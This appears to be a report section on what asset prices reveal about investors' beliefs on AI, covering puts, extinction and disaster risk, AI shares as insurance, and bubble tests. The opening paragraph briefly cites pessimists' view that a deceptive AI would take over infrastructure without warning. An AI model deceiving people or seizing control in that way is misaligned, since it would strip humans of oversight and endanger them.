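The trades Cowen has in mind depend on other people changing their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Some pessimists told him that this won't happen, because a deceptive AI would take over without warning. One wrote on Twitter that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) replies that the person who wrote this is already worried. Cowen finds it odd that someone convinced by the current evidence would expect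 further evidence to convince nobody else. He also asks why anyone would hold the view so firmly now if no further evidence is coming.

Commenters on Chow and colleagues' 2023 essay argued that someone who foresees an AI catastrophe may never profit from it. Traders profit from foresight when everyone later agrees on what happened, and people seldom agree about an event years before it. Astronomers could settle in advance whether an asteroid will hit, but people may keep arguing about AI until the catastrophe itself, when it would be too late to profit.

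This answer is convincing about a general belief in extinction, but investors don't need to believe in extinction to sell. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman discusses a 2026 memo by the firm Citrini Research that describes, as if from 2028, an economic crisis caused by AI. Some reports said the memo contributed to a fall in the market the following Monday, though Krugman didn't know whether this was true. If it was, the memo helped make some puts profitable even though the crisis it described was fictional.

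Evidence that AI is dangerous can also raise share prices, because it is often evidence that AI is powerful. Suppose an incident persuades investors that there is a 10% chance of extinction before an AI company earns most of its profits, and that those profits will be 20% higher than they had expected if humanity survives. The shares are now worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as before, so the pessimist's puts have lost value even though investors have become more afraid.

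Puts on AI companies would be more likely to pay off if governments reacted to such an incident by restricting AI. A pessimist counting on that reaction has to be right about both the danger and the political response.

### Disasters that people survive

Cowen's advice works best for disasters that leave people alive but poorer, such as a cyberattack that shuts down power grids or a war over chip factories. Money is worth more to them after such an event, so M rises instead of falling to zero.

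In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) used the economic collapses of the two world wars and the Great Depression to estimate how often disasters happen. He argued that fear of disasters explains why shares have returned so much more than safe assets and why safe interest rates have been so low. The earlier working paper, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, suggests that this fear may also explain why expected real interest rates were low in the United States during major wars, when shares were cheap compared with profits.

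Extinction risk and disaster risk therefore push interest rates in opposite directions. The table shows roughly how much a 1% yearly chance of each event would change a safe interest rate, assuming the disaster would cut everyone's spending by 40% and the government would still repay its debts afterward. As in the interest-rate argument, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

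| Event with a 1% yearly chance | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +1 point | +1 point |
| Disaster that cuts spending by 40% | −0.7 points | −3.6 points |

Someone who expects extinction should short long-term government bonds, while someone who expects a survivable disaster should buy them. With γ at 1, a 1% chance of extinction combined with a 1.5% chance of the disaster would leave the interest rate the same as if investors feared neither.

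Many pessimists think that a bad financial crisis and a collapse of society are both possible. As Cowen says, they have a good reason to own some safe bonds or put options, even if they expect AI to make the economy boom first. But these assets depend on a working government, broker and exchange, so they protect better against a financial crisis than against a collapse of society.

### Owning AI shares in order to give the money away

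Some pessimists want money mainly to reduce the danger. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed *mission hedging* for charitable foundations. A foundation that fights climate change might invest more in oil companies, so that it has more money to spend if the oil business grows and does more damage. By the same logic, someone who funds AI safety research might buy AI shares.

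Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An investment of $100 in AI shares becomes $180 if progress is fast and $40 if it is slow, while $100 in an index fund becomes $115 either way. The index fund earns more on average. But if a dollar given to safety research does three times as much good when progress is fast, donating the proceeds of the AI shares does about a quarter more good on average.

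The result depends heavily on how quickly extra donations lose their effect. If each dollar does the same good no matter how much the donor gives, AI shares are the better choice as long as money is at least 1.15 times as useful in the fast world. If the good done grows only with the logarithm of the donation, money must be at least about 2.4 times as useful there.

Critics of the idea also point to the risk of owning so few kinds of shares. If two portfolios both have an average yearly return of about 6%, but one has a volatility of 15% and the other 30%, the first grows at about 5% a year over the long run and the second at about 1.6%, because large losses take even larger gains to make up.

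It is also unclear whether money is more useful when progress is fast. Research takes years, and a donor whose shares rise sharply shortly before a catastrophe may find nothing useful left to fund. If money does the most good early, the donor should give it away now. AI shares might also fall when money is needed most, for example after an accident that leads to strict regulation.

In a 2019 interview with the American Economic Association, Roth Tran did not argue against divestment in general and called this approach "a specific strategy for specific foundations." Universities, for example, have goals too broad for it. An AI safety donor is a better fit, but owning AI shares also gives the donor a financial interest in the companies whose work they fear.

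### How much do the missing short positions tell us?

The absence of bearish trades is weak evidence that a catastrophe pessimist is insincere, because sincere pessimists have many reasons not to make them. Suppose 5% of sincere pessimists would short the market or buy puts, compared with 1% of insincere ones. An observer who is 80% sure that a pessimist is sincere should still be 79% sure after learning that the pessimist has made no such trade. A large unexplained pension contribution would be stronger evidence of insincerity.

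Caplan, who enjoys betting against pessimists, also rejects the stock market as a test. He argued on Econlib (2021) that someone can be right about a disputed fact and have no reason to trade shares, because share prices may already reflect it. In another Econlib post, he doubted that even perfect foresight about Covid and its effect on every economy would have let anyone predict share prices. A bet on the disputed fact itself avoids this problem, but a bet on extinction is possible only if the sceptic pays first.

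The absence of these trades is even weaker evidence about whether the pessimists are right. If extinction came without warning, share prices beforehand would be much the same whether its probability was 2% or 60%, apart from the effect on interest rates. Market prices are better evidence about predictions of a series of visible, worsening disasters, because investors would expect to survive the first ones and would pay for protection against them.

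Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for pessimists who think AI will probably halve the stock market within ten years and who have $10,000 a year to spare. They could buy puts that are cheap given that forecast. Those who don't may dislike finance or never have looked at the price, but they may also be less sure of the forecast than they sound.

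## What do AI valuations reveal about what investors believe?

AI valuations reveal less about investors' expectations than they seem to, because very different beliefs can lead to the same price. One reason is Miller's argument that pessimists who can't or won't sell short have little effect on the price. Even if anyone could sell short for free, uncertainty about a company's growth could raise its share price, and some people might buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI.

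### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Suppose a company earns $2.50 a share this year and reinvests all its earnings for ten years, after which its shares will trade at 20 times yearly earnings. Investors want a return of 8% a year. If they are certain that earnings will grow by 10% a year, a share is worth

20 × $2.50 × 1.10^10 / 1.08^10 = $60

If investors think that growth of 0% and 20% are equally likely, they still expect 10% on average, but the share is worth $83. Growth of 20% multiplies earnings by six in ten years, while zero growth leaves them unchanged, so the good case adds more to the price than the bad case takes away.

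This works as long as the company is a small part of what investors own. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, modelled what happens when a new technology becomes important enough to affect everyone's wealth. At first, most of the economy uses an old technology and a few small companies use the new one. Nobody knows how much the new technology raises productivity, but investors learn about this by watching the small companies. If they become confident enough in the new technology, the whole economy switches to it and can't switch back.

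While a switch is very unlikely, the share price of the small companies, relative to the capital invested in them, is proportional to

e^(Aψ + ½A²σ²)

Here ψ is investors' best estimate of the productivity gain, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and A grows with the number of years the companies have left to benefit. With Pástor and Veronesi's numbers, A is about 26 and σ is 4 percentage points when the technology appears, so uncertainty alone raises the price by more than 70%.

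The effect reverses once the whole economy depends on the new technology. If the technology disappoints, investors lose money on their shares just as they become poorer in other ways, so they demand a higher return for holding them. In the formula, ½A²σ² becomes ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ², where γ measures risk aversion. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which makes this term negative and seven times as large. When the decision to switch is a close call, shares in the small companies are worth less than a quarter as much if the economy switches as if it doesn't.

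Good news about a technology could therefore lower the share prices of its pioneers. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy switched to the new technology in about 2% of them. In those histories, the pioneers' valuations rose on average and then fell for about five years, even though every investor was rational and none expected the fall. They found similar patterns in American railroad shares in the 1850s and in internet shares around 2000. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI and predicts that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

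Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the original code in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* and found that the boom and bust depend on an artificial assumption. With the original parameters, share prices fall before the switch only if the economy must make its decision on one fixed date. Close to that date, a little good news can change the expectation from never switching to switching immediately. If companies can switch whenever they like, good news brings the switch forward gradually, and prices keep rising.

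The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, profits and share prices fell together. AI companies' profits and share prices both rose between October 2022 and December 2025, even though many businesses were already adopting AI.

Gutierrez and Ready's criticism does not undermine the first half of the argument, that uncertainty raises the price of a company too small to affect investors' total wealth. This probably applies better to small AI companies than to the largest ones. The twelve large AI-linked companies that Sarkar and Wells (2026) studied in *Is There an AI Bubble?* were worth about $25 trillion in total in March 2026. If AI disappoints, many shareholders will become noticeably poorer, so uncertainty may already be lowering these companies' prices.

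### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also pay extra for AI shares because they fear AI. In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly becomes much more productive. Total spending in the economy then rises by 50%, but the typical household's portion halves because the gains go to founders and early investors, so the household spends 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it did before. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much to the household as before.

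Total dividends grow by half, and the portion paid by AI companies rises from 15% to 32%, so AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large. Other companies' dividends become only 1.2 times as large. AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs the money. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of the event | AI shares | Other shares |
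|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five chance that it brings extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk makes AI shares less attractive because nobody can collect on the insurance.

With a 1% yearly chance of the event, the household expects to earn about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. It accepts the lower return because AI shares insure it against the event. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the high price of AI shares that investors expect them to beat the rest of the market.

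The premium could also disappear without any news about AI. Suppose the government credibly promises to take 10% of what AI owners spend after such an event and give it to households, with 5% of that money lost in the transfer. Household spending would then fall by 12% instead of 25%. In the model, the price of AI shares would drop from 26.5 to about 15 times dividends.

AI agents wrote this paper from an outline of about a page and a half, and Chen added a preface and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written, because the outline should have left out extinction risk at that point. Proposition 3 is about whether households would block AI development, so the error does not affect the prices in the table. The simplified price formula in Proposition 1 needs more care, because it assumes that every later event would multiply AI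 dividends as much as the first. With a 1% chance, it gives a ratio of 76 instead of 26.5.

A bigger weakness is the lack of evidence that people buy AI shares for this reason. Chen points out that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but higher profits at technology companies could explain that even if investors don't fear AI.

### One price, three sets of beliefs

Suppose shares of the company in the first example now cost $100, or 40 times this year's earnings. As before, they will trade at 20 times earnings in ten years, and investors want a return of 8% a year. At least three sets of beliefs would lead investors to pay about $100.

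| What investors believe | Average yearly growth they expect | Most likely share price in ten years | Return they expect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings will certainly grow by 15.8% a year | 15.8% | $216 | 8% |
| There is an 80% chance of 5% growth and a 20% chance of 31% growth | 10.2% | $81 | 8% |
| There is a 90% chance of 8% growth and a 10% chance of 22% growth, in which case AI also takes many investors' jobs | 9.4% | $108 | 3% |

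The investors in the first row are confident in a long, fairly ordinary boom. Those in the second think they will probably lose money, but hope for a spectacular success. Those in the third are buying insurance. They discount payoffs in ordinary futures at 8% a year, but an extra dollar is 3.2 times as valuable to them if AI takes their jobs, as in Chen's model.

A forecaster could use this price to infer a 0%, 10% or 20% chance of an AI-driven transformation. Even the fastest growth in the table is for one company's earnings, which is very different from the 30% growth of a whole economy that transformation optimists have in mind.

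If investors are content with a return of 6% a year, certain growth of 13.6% is also enough to justify the price. The shares can also cost $100 if a few wealthy investors hold the beliefs in the first row and everyone else expects 5% growth, as long as the others don't sell short.

### What to read alongside the price

High lending fees, such as ChronoScale's, and gaps between option and share prices, such as Palm's, are signs that pessimists can't easily trade. The gap reflects expected borrowing costs over the whole life of the options, whereas a lender can change the fee from one day to the next. If a synthetic short made from three-month options raises only $97 on a $100 share, traders must expect borrowing the share to cost about 3% over the three months, or 12% a year, including the risk of a recall.

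Short interest shows how many pessimists have traded, and short sellers tend to be well informed. In *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (2008), Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang studied short sales on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004. The most heavily shorted shares did 1.16% worse than the least shorted over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk. The difference was 1.43% when the researchers counted only institutions' short sales of individual shares.

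Short sellers also seem to be informed about the market as a whole. In *Short interest and aggregate stock returns*, Rapach, Ringgenberg and Zhou (2016) used monthly data from 1973 to 2014. They divided the number of each company's shares sold short by the number issued, and combined the results into one index (CFA Institute, 2016). High values predicted low market returns. The index explained about 13% of the variation in yearly returns, more than other well-known predictors did. It worked mostly by predicting companies' cash flows, so short sellers apparently saw bad business news coming.

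This evidence suggests that the record short interest of 2026 is a warning. Hedgeweek reports that short interest in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange reached 9% of their shares in late June, compared with about 5% during the global financial crisis. But short interest explained only 13% of the variation in returns, and some of today's short positions are hedges. The S&P 500 had also gained 18% since late March, so pessimists who acted on the same warning in the spring had probably lost money.

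Credit spreads help separate high expectations from high uncertainty. A company's credit spread is the extra interest it pays to borrow compared with the government. Lenders never receive more than they are owed, so they care about how badly things could go and very little about how well.

Suppose a company owes lenders $50 a share, due next year. If its business will certainly be worth $150 a share then, shareholders will get $100 and lenders $50. If the business is equally likely to be worth $270 or $30, the average is still $150, but shareholders will get $220 or nothing, an average of $110. Lenders will get $50 or $30, an average of $40. The uncertainty makes the shares more valuable and the debt less valuable.

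If an AI company's share price and credit spread rise together, investors have probably become less certain about its future. If the share price rises and the spread falls, they have probably become more optimistic. When the share price falls and the spread rises, as happened to Oracle in late 2025, the simplest explanation is that investors expect less from the company. This method only works for companies with a lot of debt, and spreads also react to what lenders can earn elsewhere.

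### What bubble tests have found

Another approach is to look for signs of a bubble in the prices themselves. Wang and Chen propose combining five kinds of evidence: how much a company depends on AI, what its expected profits are worth, whether its price is accelerating, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its investments can pay for themselves. Although their paper's subtitle calls it a "Multi-Method Evaluation", they ran no tests of their own. Their verdict, a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", is a judgement based on published figures and earlier research.

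The most useful of the five may be the last. Investment in data centres pays off only if

yearly AI revenue ≥ investment / L + running costs + r × capital

where L is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the return that investors require. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that cost $10 billion a year to run, and investors want 10%. If the equipment lasts five years, the company needs $40 billion of revenue a year. If it lasts only three, the company needs $53 billion. Two analysts who agree about the demand for AI can therefore disagree about whether the company is overvalued because they disagree about how fast chips wear out or become obsolete.

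Wang and Chen add that a market can look like a bubble for years before it corrects, and that profit growth can bring valuations back to normal without a fall in prices.

Researchers who do run tests usually look for prices that feed on themselves. How much an ordinary share's price changes has little to do with how high it already is, but in a bubble, higher prices lead to bigger rises. The usual test estimates the equation

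change in price = α + β × previous price + noise

over many different periods, and reports a bubble if β is clearly above zero in one of them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, showed that a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. They simulated share prices with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years and then faded. The test should have reported a bubble in about 5% of the simulations by chance, but it reported one in 93% when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to price-dividend ratios.

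They then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's rise could be explained by productivity, information technology spending and patents, and tested the rest for a bubble. For the dot-com boom, they still found signs of a bubble between December 1999 and March 2000, but the evidence was weak and vanished in several versions of the test. For 2020 to 2025 they found no bubble, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level that the technology measures implied.

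Chen and colleagues accept that a boom can hide part of a bubble from their method. If investors are too enthusiastic about AI, companies can easily raise money for data centres. That increases spending on information technology, which raises the estimate of what the shares should be worth. Their result therefore limits how large an unexplained bubble could be without ruling one out.

Sarkar and Wells tested individual companies and allowed for changes in volatility, which can also cause false alarms. The usual test found bubbles in 11 of their 12 companies between 2022 and 2026, and their own test found them in six. At their threshold, the test would flag about one of the 12 companies even if none had a bubble. They dated Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron entered bubbles in the autumn of 2025 that were still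 under way when the data ended. Like Chen and colleagues, they found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole.

Both studies find a bubble in Tesla in 2020 and 2021, but they disagree about Alphabet and Nvidia. Chen and colleagues no longer found bubbles in either company after accounting for its revenue and research spending.

Traders could hardly have profited from these results. Nvidia's shares did not crash when its bubble supposedly ended in September 2024. They cost $147 two months later and $226 in October 2026. Micron's shares more than tripled in the spring of 2026, and even after falling 36% in July they cost about twice as much as in March. Someone who had shorted them in March because of the test would have lost a lot of money, despite being right about the instability.

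### How prices misstate each belief

Each kind of investor faces different obstacles, so prices misstate their beliefs in different directions. In the table, a price "understates" a belief if someone who took the price at face value would underestimate how strongly informed investors hold the belief or how many of them hold it.

| Belief | Assets that pay if it is right | Main obstacle | How prices misstate it |
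|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation pessimism | Short sales, put options | The price may rise a long way before it falls, and some shares are hard to borrow | They understate it, most of all for private and newly listed companies |
| Valuation optimism | Shares, call options, shares bought with borrowed money | Investors who want to bet more than their own money risk a margin call | They overstate it when lenders are generous and understate it during forced selling |
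| Transformation optimism | AI shares, short positions in long-term government bonds | The gains may go to other companies, or to so few people that bond yields fall | Bond yields probably understate it, and AI shares can err either way |
| Catastrophe pessimism | Put options on the market, bets that pay the pessimist first | Nobody can spend the winnings after extinction | They barely reflect it, except where investors expect to survive the disaster |

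AI share prices overstate investors' belief that AI will be transformative when buyers expect only a few good years of chip sales, and understate it when buyers expect competitors or governments to take the profits. Prices of long-dated event contracts tend to overstate this belief, because sceptics earn too little from selling the contracts to make it worthwhile.

### Why a fall in AI shares is hard to interpret

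Falling prices are as ambiguous as high ones. Suppose an AI company earns a fraction s of the whole industry's yearly profits, Π, and that these stay the same forever. At a discount rate of r, it is worth

s × Π / r

If the industry earns $50 billion a year, the company takes 20% of that and r is 5%, the company is worth $200 billion. It loses a fifth of its value if investors cut their estimate of industry profits to $40 billion, if they expect the company to take 16% of the profits instead of 20%, or if r rises to 6.25%. Only the first change could mean that AI is less useful than investors thought.

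Even lower industry profits are poor evidence of weaker AI. If several companies offer equally good models, they may have to cut prices until their customers receive most of the benefit. Nvidia's shares, for instance, fell 17% after DeepSeek's announcement, which was good news about AI progress.

Comparing companies can help identify why AI valuations have fallen. If lenders have become more cautious, shares in the companies that borrow most, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, should fall more than Microsoft's, and credit spreads should widen. If one company is losing to another, its rival's shares should rise. If investors have lost confidence in AI itself, the valuations of chipmakers and AI labs should fall together, and shares in software companies whose business AI threatened should recover.

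These comparisons are still imprecise because the causes overlap. A lab that loses customers may need to spend more on training to catch up, and lenders may then worry about its debts. If lenders stop financing data centres, chipmakers sell less and AI may improve more slowly. Some competitors also aren't publicly traded. While OpenAI is private, customers who leave Anthropic for OpenAI lower Anthropic's share price, but OpenAI has no public share price that would rise to show where they went.

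In July 2026, for example, chip shares fell steeply while shorts on software companies lost money. A loss of confidence in AI would produce those moves, but Aschenbrenner's fund was also pushing prices in the same direction that month by selling chip shares and buying back software shares it had shorted.
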